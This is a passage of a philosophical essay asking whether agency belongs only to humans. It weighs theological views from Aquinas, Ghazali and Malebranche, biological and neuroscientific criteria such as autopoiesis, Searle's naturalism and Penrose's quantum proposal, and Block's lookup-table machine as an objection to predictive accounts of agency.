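Cutter's other argument starts from the fact that people who believe in souls ascribe them to living human bodies but not to rocks or corpses. He conjectures that a soul is present wherever a body is fit to have one, meaning that the body can work together with the soul's powers. Human bodies are fit because our senses give the soul detailed information about our surroundings, our behaviour is varied enough to express our thoughts, and our brains store memories and hold intermediate results while we reason. A soul joined to a rock would learn almost nothing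 from the rock's temperature, which roughly follows the weather, and could never express its thoughts. A machine organised like a human brain would be as fit as we are, so if the conjecture is true, the machine would have a soul.

The conjecture accounts for rocks and corpses, but so do its rivals. One rival is that God gives rational souls only to bodies of human descent. Another is that God gives them only to living flesh that can feel. Every body that believers agree has a rational soul fits all three descriptions, so we can't use these cases to determine which description matters. Someone with no reason to prefer any of them might give each a probability of about a third, which is more than Cutter asks for. A dualist who wants to give the conjecture a much lower probability needs a positive reason, and three are available.

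A believer might say that God creates each soul directly, so no arrangement of matter can oblige him to provide one. But as Cutter notes, believers expect the next human embryo to receive a soul, at conception or later, so they already rely on some regularity in what God does. They can't work out which regularity it is just from the claim that God creates souls directly.

He might instead say that a rational soul needs a living body that feels. Aquinas agreed that a body must suit its soul. He concluded that ours needs a good sense of touch, because the intellect learns through the senses and, he thought, the other senses depend on touch. On this view, a robot with pressure sensors in its fingers is fit for a soul only if it feels what it touches, and being organised like us may not be enough to make it feel. This is the most promising of the three replies, but it requires an argument that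 only flesh can feel.

Finally, he might say that God has told us only about human souls. Genesis does not mention computers, but we would not expect it to, whether or not God planned to give them souls. A Christian can strengthen this argument by saying that God gave humans souls as part of a particular history, in which humans fell and God became human to save them. Machines have no place in that history, but neither do the aliens, so a Christian who argues this way should also doubt that the aliens have souls.

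Even if Cutter is right, his argument doesn't show that the chess program has a soul, because the program is not organised like a brain and can do only one thing. The argument does make it harder for the theologian to be confident that no machine could ever have a soul.

### Aquinas on what animals do voluntarily

The theologian's first premise, that agency requires a rational soul, is open to dispute even within Catholic thought. In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers John of Damascus's claim that animals do not act but are "acted upon". He concludes that animals do share in voluntary action, though imperfectly, and cites Aristotle, who said the same of animals and children.

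For Aquinas, a voluntary act starts within the one who does it and involves some knowledge of its end. A man who goes to the kitchen for bread understands that the bread is his goal and that walking is a way to get it, so he can consider whether to go. A dog trotting to its bowl perceives the food but does not understand it as a goal. According to Aquinas Online, this kind of knowledge moves the animal at once, without deliberation.

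In *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, Aquinas still denies that animals choose, even when a sheep eats one kind of grass and refuses another. But the sheep's movement comes from within, and it perceives what it is after. That is enough for agency in some of the weaker senses, and it resembles Anscombe's example of the cat stalking a bird. A Catholic can therefore follow Aquinas, hold that only humans are moral agents, and still reject the thesis that only humans are agents.

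This also puts the chess program further from us than the sheep, because on Aquinas's view the program perceives nothing. Turing might have preferred this grouping, since he said the theological objection would convince him more if it classed animals with humans. He thought living and lifeless things differ more than humans and other animals do.

### Agents without bodies, and bodies without power

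In Judaism, Christianity and Islam, God and the angels act without bodies like ours. The humans-only thesis does not consider them, but a believer cannot deny that a machine is an agent just because it has no brain, since angels have no brains either. The believer has to show that the machine lacks an intellect and a will.

In the Book of Tobit, the angel Raphael travels with a young man and seems to eat and drink. Aquinas held that an angel can move a body without being its soul, so the body is not really alive. This gives a Thomist another answer to Cutter, who leaves open whether the union of soul and body is just their effects on each other. An angel could steer a robot, and the robot could affect what the angel did next, but on Aquinas's view the angel would be the only agent.

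Occasionalists go further and hold that God is the only real cause of anything. Ghazali, who denied that fire is an agent, gave the classic example. He wrote that when a flame touches cotton, we see the cotton burn but do not see the flame cause the burning. In his view, God could create the burning directly or leave the cotton unharmed. Scholars disagree about whether Ghazali denied that created things have any power at all.

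The French priest Nicolas Malebranche argued in *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) that a true cause must have a necessary connection with its effect, and that only the will of an all-powerful God has one. In his view, when you decide to raise your arm, your decision is only the occasion on which God raises it. He added that most people don't know which nerves and muscles they would have to use, so they could hardly be moving the arm themselves.

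If occasionalism is right, God moves both the chess player's hand and the chess program's queen, and neither the player nor the program causes the move. An occasionalist who still wants to call the player an agent has to find something other than causal power that makes the action hers. Ghazali's school held that people "acquire" the actions God creates, and that God also creates a power in the person that accompanies the action. Critics found this so hard to understand that "acquisition" became a byword for obscurity. Malebranche gave people a larger role. He thought God draws every will towards the good in general, but we can settle for a particular good or withhold our consent and keep looking. He insisted that consenting produces nothing new in the world, so it takes nothing away from God's power. It is hard to see how that can be right if what we do next depends on whether we consent.

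Occasionalists believe that only God causes events, so they cannot mean that only humans cause events when they say that only humans are agents. They need a further doctrine to explain why dogs do not acquire their actions as humans do.

### Stones that are alive

Other traditions recognise far more agents. *'Turing Animism' and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026) describes animist societies in which people deal with animals, spirits and places much as they deal with one another. They owe them something in return for what they take and follow rules about how to approach them. Animists need not think everything is an agent. The anthropologist Irving Hallowell asked an old Ojibwe man in Canada whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered that not all of them were, but some were.

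The 2026 paper offers an evolutionary explanation. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses less than one who mistakes a bear for a boulder, so we have evolved to detect minds too readily. The paper proposes that chatbots trigger the same tendency in people who no longer have customs for managing it, and that these people sense a soul where there is only an imitation. This explanation makes a feeling of presence weaker evidence of a mind. But it cannot show that any particular stone or chatbot lacks one, because we would also have the feeling in front of a real bear.

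The theologian thinks the Ojibwe man is mistaken about the stones. The theologian may well be right, but he can't appeal to what religions in general teach to defend the view that agency should be attributed only to humans.

### Theologians on machine selves

Theologians who write about AI disagree about whether a machine could become a self. Peters (2025), in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, takes a self to be something that forms its own goals and acts on them, and argues that virtue and religion require one. He thinks language models are unlikely to develop selves because he sees them as completing sentences from statistics, but he leaves the question open for other kinds of machines. He worries that if governments restrict AI to being a tool, we may never learn whether a machine can become a self.

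Peters reports that several theologians and religious writers are more doubtful. Noreen Herzfeld, who is also a computer scientist, calls it a category error to treat AI as a person, because a computer has no consciousness, emotions or will. The Sikh writer Hardev Singh Virk says that God reserved consciousness for humans, and two Indian Christians, K. K. Jose and Binoy Jacob, say that machines cannot reflect on themselves. Virk's doctrine excludes every machine anyone could build, but the other objections would not apply to a future machine that had what current machines lack.

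By contrast, Peters quotes the Romanian Orthodox theologian Marius Dorobantu, who finds "nothing inherently prohibitive in Christian theology" about an AI one day becoming a person, sharing in the image of God or becoming religious. Dorobantu calls it a big "if" whether real selves can arise without biological life, but he thinks Christians should welcome them as neighbours if they do. The Korean theologian Daekyung Jung suggests that machines with soft, vulnerable bodies might become self-aware and then turn to religion to cope with being finite, as he thinks humans did.

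Geraci (2024) argues more boldly in *Religion among Robots* that if machines ever equal humans, believers should expect to revise their view that grace is for humans alone. He thinks we would recognise such machines partly by their religion, for example if a robot asked to join a congregation rather than chanting because it was programmed to. This test is weak, because a language model trained on the writings of many converts could ask movingly for baptism without being our equal. Geraci also compares the refusal to consider religious robots to the attitudes of colonial regimes. But the people colonisers wronged really were their equals, and whether a machine could be our equal is the point in dispute.

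### Arguing from revelation

The theologian may concede that none of his arguments proves that machines lack souls, but say he knows they do because God has revealed it. If a friend you trust looks into a sealed box and tells you it is empty, you can know this without looking yourself. Someone who thinks your friend is a liar learns nothing from his report. Similarly, revelation could give the theologian knowledge that he cannot pass on to the chess player.

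Aquinas held that a Christian can argue with people who accept part of scripture by appealing to that part. If they accept none of it, he cannot prove his doctrines to them, but he can answer their objections. So the theologian can show the chess player that his own view is consistent and that a well-played game does not refute it. The chess player can also argue from the theologian's premises without believing them, as Turing did when he appealed to God's omnipotence.

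If the chess player is undecided about religion, the doctrine should have some effect on her view. If she thinks the theologian's creed has a 10% chance of being true and implies the humans-only thesis, she must give the thesis a probability of at least 10%, because whatever a creed implies is at least as likely as the creed. But she should also give the opposite thesis at least the probability of any creed that implies it.

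The theologian also has to be right about what God revealed. Turing recalled that people had once quoted the Book of Joshua, in which the sun stands still, to refute Copernicus. Most Christians now accept the text but say that those readers misunderstood it. Genesis says that God made human beings in his image, but it does not say that he made only human beings that way. Aquinas thought that angels are more perfectly in God's image than we are.

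Laws about machines would bind people of every religion and none. The political philosopher John Rawls held that citizens may offer religious reasons for laws on fundamental matters, provided that in due course they also give reasons that people of other faiths could accept. If a legislature were deciding whether an AI system could own property, Rawls would let the theologian say that God gave souls only to humans, as long as he or his allies also argued, for example, that companies would use such systems to hide their assets. The chess player could vote with the theologian for that second reason while still believing the system was an agent. Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that Rawls's requirement is unfair to believers who think they ought to base their politics on their faith.

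## Whether any proposed scientific difference separates humans from everything else

The neurologist says that science will find what makes people, but not programs, agents, but he has not said what that might be. It could be the way living things maintain themselves, some causal power of brains, processes that no computer can carry out, choices that earlier events do not determine, or language and the ability to reflect on reasons. None of these depends on religious belief. But to support the humans-only thesis, the feature he picks must be absent from apes and bacteria as well as from the chess program, and it must be relevant to acting.

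### Things that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a system that keeps producing its own parts. They called this autopoiesis, or self-making. A cell fits this definition, but a car factory doesn't because it makes cars rather than its own machinery.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how a cell builds and maintains itself. Its metabolism produces proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins fold correctly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell regulates that fluid by moving nutrients in and waste out through its membrane, using proteins it has made and folded. If any of these processes stops for long, so do the others. A cell differs in this way from a candle flame, which also needs fuel to continue but does not make the candle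 it burns.

However, making oneself is different from acting. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde defended three conditions for minimal agency in biology.

One proposed requirement for agency is individuality, meaning that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing the membrane that separates it from the pond. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. The argument for this requirement is that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer would be an agent too and would need another observer to draw her boundary, and so on without end.

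An agent must also be the source of what it does, at least some of the time. They call this interactional asymmetry, and they find it hard to define. An agent need not supply most of the energy for its movements, since a gliding bird relies on the wind. Nor can we always identify the source from the movements themselves, since a man who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as a man who slips. They conclude that the system must change the conditions of its own interaction with the world, as the diver did by jumping, even though gravity caused the fall.

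The last proposed condition, called normativity, is that an agent must be able to succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet doesn't qualify, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremor, but the tremor serves no goal of hers, so it is not an action. Meeting a standard also doesn't count as an agent's action if someone else brings it about. A kitten needs to stay warm, but when its mother pulls it close, the mother is the one acting.

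### A bacterium and a learning robot

*E. coli*, a gut bacterium, swims by rotating long filaments. When they all turn one way it swims fairly straight, and when some reverse it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of sugar around it is rising, so on the whole it moves towards the sugar. It seems to meet all three conditions, because it builds its own membrane, it changes how it moves, and moving towards food helps to keep it alive.

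Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent when its swimming depends on its metabolism, but in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Its receptors respond to these chemicals whether or not they benefit it. It still makes sense to say that the bacterium has made a mistake by its own standard, because it will starve if it keeps following useless chemicals. One could object that the standard is no more the bacterium's own than a temperature setting is a thermostat's, since evolution fitted the receptors to the bacterium's needs as an engineer fits a thermostat to a house. But a thermostat, unlike the starving bacterium, loses nothing when the house gets cold.

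Among artificial systems, the closest comparison is with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Richard Sutton helped found the field. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) think that reinforcement learning resembles living agency more than most AI does, because the learner gathers its own experience by acting, but they warn against treating the two as equivalent. They treat whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour as a separate question from whether its standards of success are its own.

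A robot vacuum cleaner that receives a reward for each gram of dust it collects fails the individuality condition, because it neither made its casing nor maintains it. Engineers also decide where the "agent" ends when they set up a learning problem, and they often count the robot's own motors as part of its environment. The robot does better on asymmetry, since it starts moving without a push and can change its situation by going into another room.

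The robot can also learn from its rewards that one route worked better than another, without a person labelling each move as right or wrong. But the engineer sets the standard for what counts as better. If she reversed the sign of the reward, the robot would learn to avoid dust as consistently as it now collects it, and would be no worse off.

She could reward it for keeping its battery charged instead. This would make the robot more like the bacterium, but a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again once it is recharged, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food eventually falls apart. Barandiaran and colleagues call the bacterium's condition precariousness. A robot that wore out quickly and had to find materials to rebuild itself might be precarious too. They say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that other kinds of process could sustain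 themselves in a similar way, although Longin reads them as tying agency to metabolism.

Large language models do worse than the vacuum cleaner. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that such a model is neither produced nor directly affected by its own activity. They also argue that it doesn't generate its own goals, and call it "a library-that-talks". They say it fails the asymmetry condition only partially. That failure is the easiest for engineers to repair. A chatbot waits for someone to type, but a system with a long task and access to other software can work for hours, deciding what to do next as it goes, although its existence would still not depend on its success.

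A company arguably comes closer to producing itself. It replaces its staff and equipment, earns the money to pay for them, and goes bankrupt if it stops earning. Anyone who denies that a company is an agent because it doesn't produce itself has to explain why replacing employees is less like self-production than replacing proteins is.

### Whether algorithms could ever qualify

Jaeger is much more confident than Barandiaran and colleagues that no algorithm can be an agent, even if someone installs it in a robot. He gives three reasons. First, an organism's goals arise from its own organisation, whereas people impose an algorithm's goals from outside. Second, a computer program can move from one machine to another, but an organism has no separate software, because its genes encode the enzymes needed to read them. Third, organisms live in a "large world", where it is often unclear what the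 problem is, while algorithms work in a "small world" of well-defined data.

The argument about goals puts too much weight on where they came from. Suppose a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule because she wanted it to eat an oil spill. Its goal would have come from outside, yet it would feed, divide and starve like any other bacterium, and biologists would have no reason to treat it differently. Ordinary bacteria also got their goals from outside, through natural selection, though nobody intended them. The argument should instead consider how the goal now works in the bacterium, and a goal could in principle work the same way in an artificial system. Jaeger accepts that researchers can simulate self-production on a computer, but he thinks any such simulation must be incomplete, partly because of mathematical arguments by the biologist Robert Rosen that other theorists dispute.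 He also predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

The philosopher Denis Walsh helped develop the argument about large worlds in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), which he wrote with Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues. According to the editorial *Varieties of agency*, they hold that organisms have to work out what is relevant in a situation, a problem that algorithms do not face. A cook who smells smoke while the telephone rings must decide which matters, and she can do so because a fire would hurt her. Fermín Fulda, who also thinks that organisms are agents, argued in 2017 that bacteria qualify even though they do not think.

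If this is a claim about what algorithms can do, new results could undermine it. The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a solver can work out what matters from a few examples, and Barandiaran and Almendros note that AI systems improved so quickly that the test's makers twice had to release harder versions. Jaeger could reply that people designed the puzzles and that the system has nothing at stake in solving them. The first point returns to the question of where goals come from. The second is stronger, but it applies only to systems that have nothing at stake.

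The neurologist could use any of these arguments against the chess program but not against a chimpanzee, because everyone who makes them thinks that all organisms, even bacteria, are agents.

### What brains can cause

John Searle's theory, biological naturalism, starts from brains. He held that brains cause thoughts and experiences the way stomachs cause digestion, and that a computer simulation of a brain doesn't think, just as a simulation of a stomach doesn't digest pizza. In 1980 he imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching symbols. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

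Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of Searle, the rules and the room. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand a word. This did not persuade his critics, because a system entirely inside his head might still understand something that he did not.

Brains have causal powers that matter to thinking, since an anaesthetic or an injury can take away someone's capacity to think. Searle did not claim to know which of these powers are necessary. He said that whether Martians with a different chemistry could think was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He also had no doubt that dogs have minds.

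In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the related view that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his account, a brain's basic task is to regulate its body, and emotions and moods come from its predictions about the body's condition. He also warns that intelligence and consciousness are different, and that we assume they go together because they do in us. So even if he is right that no computer feels anything, computers might still act.

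The neurologist needs a further premise to get from consciousness to agency. Searle's was that an action requires an intention, and that a program without understanding has no intentions of its own. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that one can resist such arguments by accepting a more primitive kind of agency. The philosopher Tyler Burge attributes this kind to some single-celled organisms because the whole organism coordinates their behaviour. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also think that a bacterium pursues goals without being conscious. They deny that current AI has even this basic agency, because people set its objectives, but they do not rule out a future machine that is a limited moral agent and feels nothing.

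Even if Searle's premise is granted, the line would fall between creatures with suitable brains and everything else. Nobody has yet found a causal power that only human brains have. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. Humans do have some genes that no other living animal has. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues inserted one of them, ARHGAP11B, into marmoset fetuses, and the outer layer of the fetuses' brains grew larger and more folded. This gene may help explain why people are clever, but it would be strange to say that a marmoset could act only if it had the gene.

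### Gödel's theorem and the quantum brain

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that human understanding involves something no computer could do. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules. For any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic and proves only truths, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true if and only if F does not prove it. If F proved G, G would be false, but F proves only truths. So F does not prove G, and G is true.

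If F captured everything human mathematicians can establish, it could prove G, which we have just seen is true. But F cannot prove G. Penrose concluded, as the philosopher John Lucas had in 1961, that no such system captures human mathematical understanding, and so no computer program does.

The standard reply, which Putnam made in 1960, is that we have only shown that G is true if F is consistent. F can prove this too. To go further than F, we would have to know that F is consistent, but a system that captured everything mathematicians can establish might be far too complicated for us to tell. Mathematicians can also be wrong about simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms until 1902, when Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

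Penrose later tried to avoid this reply by assuming that we know our own methods of reasoning to be sound. David Chalmers replied that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are machines. Even if the argument worked, it would directly concern only people who can follow Gödel's proof, which most adults have never tried to do.

Penrose needed a physical process that no computer could imitate, and he proposed that one occurs when a quantum superposition collapses. A quantum object in a superposition of two states is in a combination of both, and an ordinary measurement finds it in one or the other. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he located these collapses in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions there would last about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too short to affect neurons, which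 take a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the calculation and got a much longer time. Whichever figure is right, apes, oak trees and yeast also have microtubules, so having them doesn't distinguish humans from other living things.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) raise a different objection in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They take an agent to be something that can build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably perform the best one. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. She values exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10, so a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one 5. The expected value of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected value is higher. To make the comparison, she has to use the same information about the weather more than once, which Adlam and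 colleagues count as copying it.

Quantum theory does not allow perfect copying of an unknown state. Imagine a machine that copies a quantum bit by turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations are linear, so if we give the machine an equal superposition of 0 and 1, we get:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Two independent copies would instead be:

½(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)

If we measure two independent copies, they will disagree half the time. The machine's two bits always agree, so the machine has linked them and has not made a copy. Someone who knows in advance that the bit is either 0 or 1, and not a superposition, can copy it perfectly. Everyday objects are easy to copy because constant contact with their surroundings leaves them in definite states like these.

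Imperfect copying helps only a little. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and averages 1/2 for a state chosen at random. The best general method makes two copies with a fidelity of 5/6 each, and fidelity falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. An agent with more options to compare would therefore have worse information about each.

Now suppose the agent is given as many perfect copies as it wants. It can try a different action on each of two copies, but it must then perform whichever action did better. Adlam and colleagues prove that no purely quantum operation does this in every case. When both trials give partly good results, linearity makes the operation perform a blend of the two actions. The four quantum circuits they tested had an average fidelity to the desired result of about 2/3, not much better than chance.

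This leaves Penrose and Hameroff with a dilemma. If a quantum system in the brain has no information about what kind of states its inputs will be in, it cannot make the copies that deliberation needs. If it has that information, it may be able to deliberate, but ordinary, non-quantum processing would seem to do just as well. Penrose and Hameroff could say that consciousness is quantum and deliberation is not, but they would have to explain how the two affect each other. Adlam and colleagues have not shown that quantum effects play no part in human thought. But they find that agency requires reliable copying, a resource computers have in abundance.

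### Choices that nothing earlier settles

Some philosophers think that when a person acts freely, she herself causes the action, and no combination of earlier events makes her do it. They call this agent causation. In 1964 Roderick Chisholm wrote that each of us, when we act, is a "prime mover unmoved", a description philosophers had usually kept for God. If a neurologist found this power only in human brains, that difference would clearly matter to agency.

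It isn't clear what the neurologist should look for. Suppose physics gives an event in a woman's brain a 32% chance of happening whenever she faces a certain kind of choice, and that it happens when she chooses to tell the truth. Over 10,000 such choices, we should expect about 3,200 of these events, with a standard deviation of about 47. If the count is close to 3,200, the neurologist has no evidence that she is doing anything beyond what physics predicts. If it is 3,500, more than six standard deviations too high, he may have discovered something, but he would first have to rule out a mistake in the physics or in the 32% estimate. Derk Pereboom argued in 2001 that if agents were free to depart from the physical probabilities, it would be a wild coincidence if their choices always matched them.

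Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, calls a system that obeys neither deterministic nor probabilistic physical laws a "supernatural agent", and says that such a system would contradict what we know of physics. He thinks humans are "independent" agents, meaning systems whose inner workings are too complicated for us to reconstruct, so that from our point of view they could do any of several things. His simplest model of choice is a hot body that occasionally gives some heat to one of several cooler ones. With eight cooler bodies, each "choice" produces log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information. Although few people would call this choosing, it shows that a system can settle which of several things happens without breaking physical laws. On Rovelli's definition, a large language model may be as independent as we are.

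Agent causation, if it exists, is not obviously limited to humans either. Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that many other animals, like humans, settle matters that the past leaves open. When a cat is deciding when to pounce, the timing seems open until it moves. If we knew that people have this power only from our own experience of choosing, we could not check whether the cat has it.

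### Language and reasons

Language looks more promising, because no other animal has anything quite like it. Davidson confined belief, and so agency, to creatures that have it. His argument in *Rational Animals* (1982) runs roughly as follows:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of a belief.
2. To have the concept of a belief, it must have language.
3. Therefore, only creatures with language have beliefs.

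If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you are surprised. Davidson thought that this surprise requires you to realise that your belief was false, and so to understand the difference between what you believed and how things are. He thought that we get the idea of this difference from talking with other people about a world we share.

If a dog chases a cat up an oak and keeps barking at the oak after the cat has jumped to a maple, the dog seems to have a false belief about where the cat is. Davidson asked whether the dog also believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, if that tree is the oak. Nothing the dog does seems to settle this, so he doubted that it believes anything so definite. But a creature's thoughts might be less definite than our sentences and still guide what it does. A creature can also make a mistake and correct it without having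 the idea of being wrong.

Apes may even have something like the idea of a false belief. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films in which someone moved an object while a man was away. When he came back, the apes tended to look first where he would wrongly expect to find it. Psychologists disagree about whether the apes were tracking what he believed or following a simpler rule. If the apes were tracking his belief, Davidson's second premise is false.

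The same criterion may not separate humans from machines. If being able to talk is enough for having beliefs, language models may have them. Davidson would have objected, because he thought words have meaning only if the speaker has had the right kind of dealings with the things they refer to. This requirement is reasonable, but a robot that learned to talk while handling cups and opening doors might satisfy it.

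In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard says that other animals act, but that their instincts determine what they respond to and how. She thinks human action is special because only humans can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. A hungry dog that sees a sandwich will try to take it, but a hungry woman can ask herself whether it belongs to someone else. Korsgaard thinks this ability is why people have moral obligations and dogs do not.

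Frankfurt's view is similar. He used the word "wantons" for creatures that do not care which of their desires move them, including very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires. But in *The Problem of Action* (1978) he argued that even a spider acts. It moves its legs when it walks, but not when a boy pulls them with strings. He thought philosophers should not assume that action requires anything found only in people.

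It is unclear whether a machine could reflect in the relevant way. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who have grown up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on the systems that they cannot critically revise. The comparison may overstate the systems' ability to reflect, since oppressed people sometimes see through what they have learned. But reflection is something a system does, and Frankfurt's account does not require it to happen in a human brain.

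### Where each line falls

The table shows roughly which beings would count as agents if each difference were the criterion for agency. Korsgaard and Frankfurt use reflection to mark a special kind of agency rather than agency in general, so the reflection row applies their ideas more strictly than they did.

| What agency would require | Human adult | Infant | Ape | Bacterium | Company | AI system |
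|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-maintaining organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Not at present |
| The causal powers of brains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not by running a program |
| Quantum collapse in microtubules | If the theory is true | If the theory is true | If the theory is true | No | No | Not on ordinary computers |
| Seeing that a Gödel sentence is true | Some | No | No | No | Only through its staff | Disputed |
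| Agent causation | Not detectable so far | Not detectable so far | Not detectable so far | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not detectable so far |
| Language | Nearly all | No | Not fully | No | Only through its staff | Disputed |
| Reflection on one's own desires | Most | No | Probably not | No | Disputed | Disputed |

No difference in the table applies to all humans and only humans. Language and reflection come closest, but they leave out infants. The humans-only thesis allows that some humans are not agents, but babies do seem to act. In the 1960s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile over the cot, so that the mobile moved when the baby kicked. Babies of about three months soon kicked much more often. It is hard to believe that these kicks merely happened to them, and anyone who says the babies were making the mobile move will struggle to deny that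 a chimpanzee acts when it fishes for termites.

Davidson accepted that a week-old infant is no more a rational creature than a snail is, although he said we may choose to call the infant rational because it will probably become so or because it belongs to a species whose members do. According to Wong, the older assumption that action requires language is chauvinistic, because it turns what is true of healthy adults into a requirement for everyone. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) similarly objects that taking human agency as the standard excludes most animals as well as machines.

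The neurologist could combine two differences and say that an agent is a living thing that uses language. This excludes the chess program, the company and the ape, but also the baby. To include the baby, he could say that an agent is a living thing whose species normally learns to talk. This gives the result he wants, but it makes the baby an agent because of what other people can do. It would also exclude a chimpanzee that somehow learned to speak fluently, no matter how well it explained its reasons.

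The neurologist might instead say that a baby is an agent because she will learn to talk. But someone who will be able to swim next year cannot swim now, and some children will never learn to talk. The theologian can avoid this difficulty because he believes the baby already has a rational soul, even though she cannot use its powers yet. The neurologist can appeal only to what is already in her body and brain, and nobody has found anything there that enables her to act and that a chimpanzee lacks.

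## Whether prediction can be the only criterion

The chess player holds that a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behavior better than any rival description does. The neurologist has found nothing that separates humans from everything else, but that does not make the chess player right. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett's summary of his own view, counts any system we can predict and explain by treating it as an agent as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Many of the chess player's critics think a system's internal workings matter to whether it is an agent.

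### Talking from a list

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could hold a sensible conversation by teletype without understanding any of it. Because people can type only so much in an hour, the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers storing in the machine every conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When you answer, it looks for conversations that start with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

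You would predict this machine best by treating it as Aunt Bertha. If she has quarrelled with her neighbour, you should expect the machine to complain when you mention him. But Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. Although Block is writing about intelligence, the example also applies to agency, because the machine seems to want to complain about the neighbour but has no wants.

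Christopher Peacocke imagined a similar machine with a body in *Sense and Content* (1983). The creature looks and moves like a human being but has radio equipment in its skull instead of a brain. A computer on Mars receives whatever its senses register and sends instructions back to its muscles. The computer looks up these instructions in a vast list of what a typical human would do in each situation, given everything that had happened to him. If a Martian chose the instructions, we could say that the Martian was the agent. When the computer only looks them up, there seems to be no agent at all, yet we could predict the creature as well as we predict each other.

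Dennett answers that no such list could exist. Block himself calculates how large it would be. He takes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred such sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. The programmers could save space by storing one reply to each remark and arranging the conversations as a branching tree. If fifty of the hundred sentences are the questioner's, the tree still has (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. At one atom per branch, it would have room for five of the questioner's remarks (10⁷⁵ branches) but not six (10⁹⁰).

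This is a good reason not to worry that the people we meet are working from lists, but it does not answer an objection of principle. If the predictive criterion tells us what agency is, it should give the right answer about any system we can coherently describe. A definition of "triangle" that includes a four-sided figure is wrong even if the figure is too big to draw. Block also thinks the machine might be more feasible than it looks, because most people ramble and forget what they were saying, and a much smaller list with a few conversational tricks might do as well as they do.

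A defender of prediction as the only criterion could add a condition, for example that a system must produce its replies without a search that grows explosively with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what he was arguing for. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to him, instead looks for a fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour. One such fault might be that the machine cannot reply once the hour is up. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

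His argument is less convincing when he relies on a case that anyone could try. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Someone who sees only one board will predict Jones best by treating him as a brilliant player. Someone who sees both will predict him better by expecting him to repeat whatever the other grandmaster has just played. The chess player can explain why Jones is not playing brilliantly using only her own criterion, but she can't do the same for the Aunt Bertha machine, because knowing that it looks up its replies doesn't help you predict them unless you also have the list.

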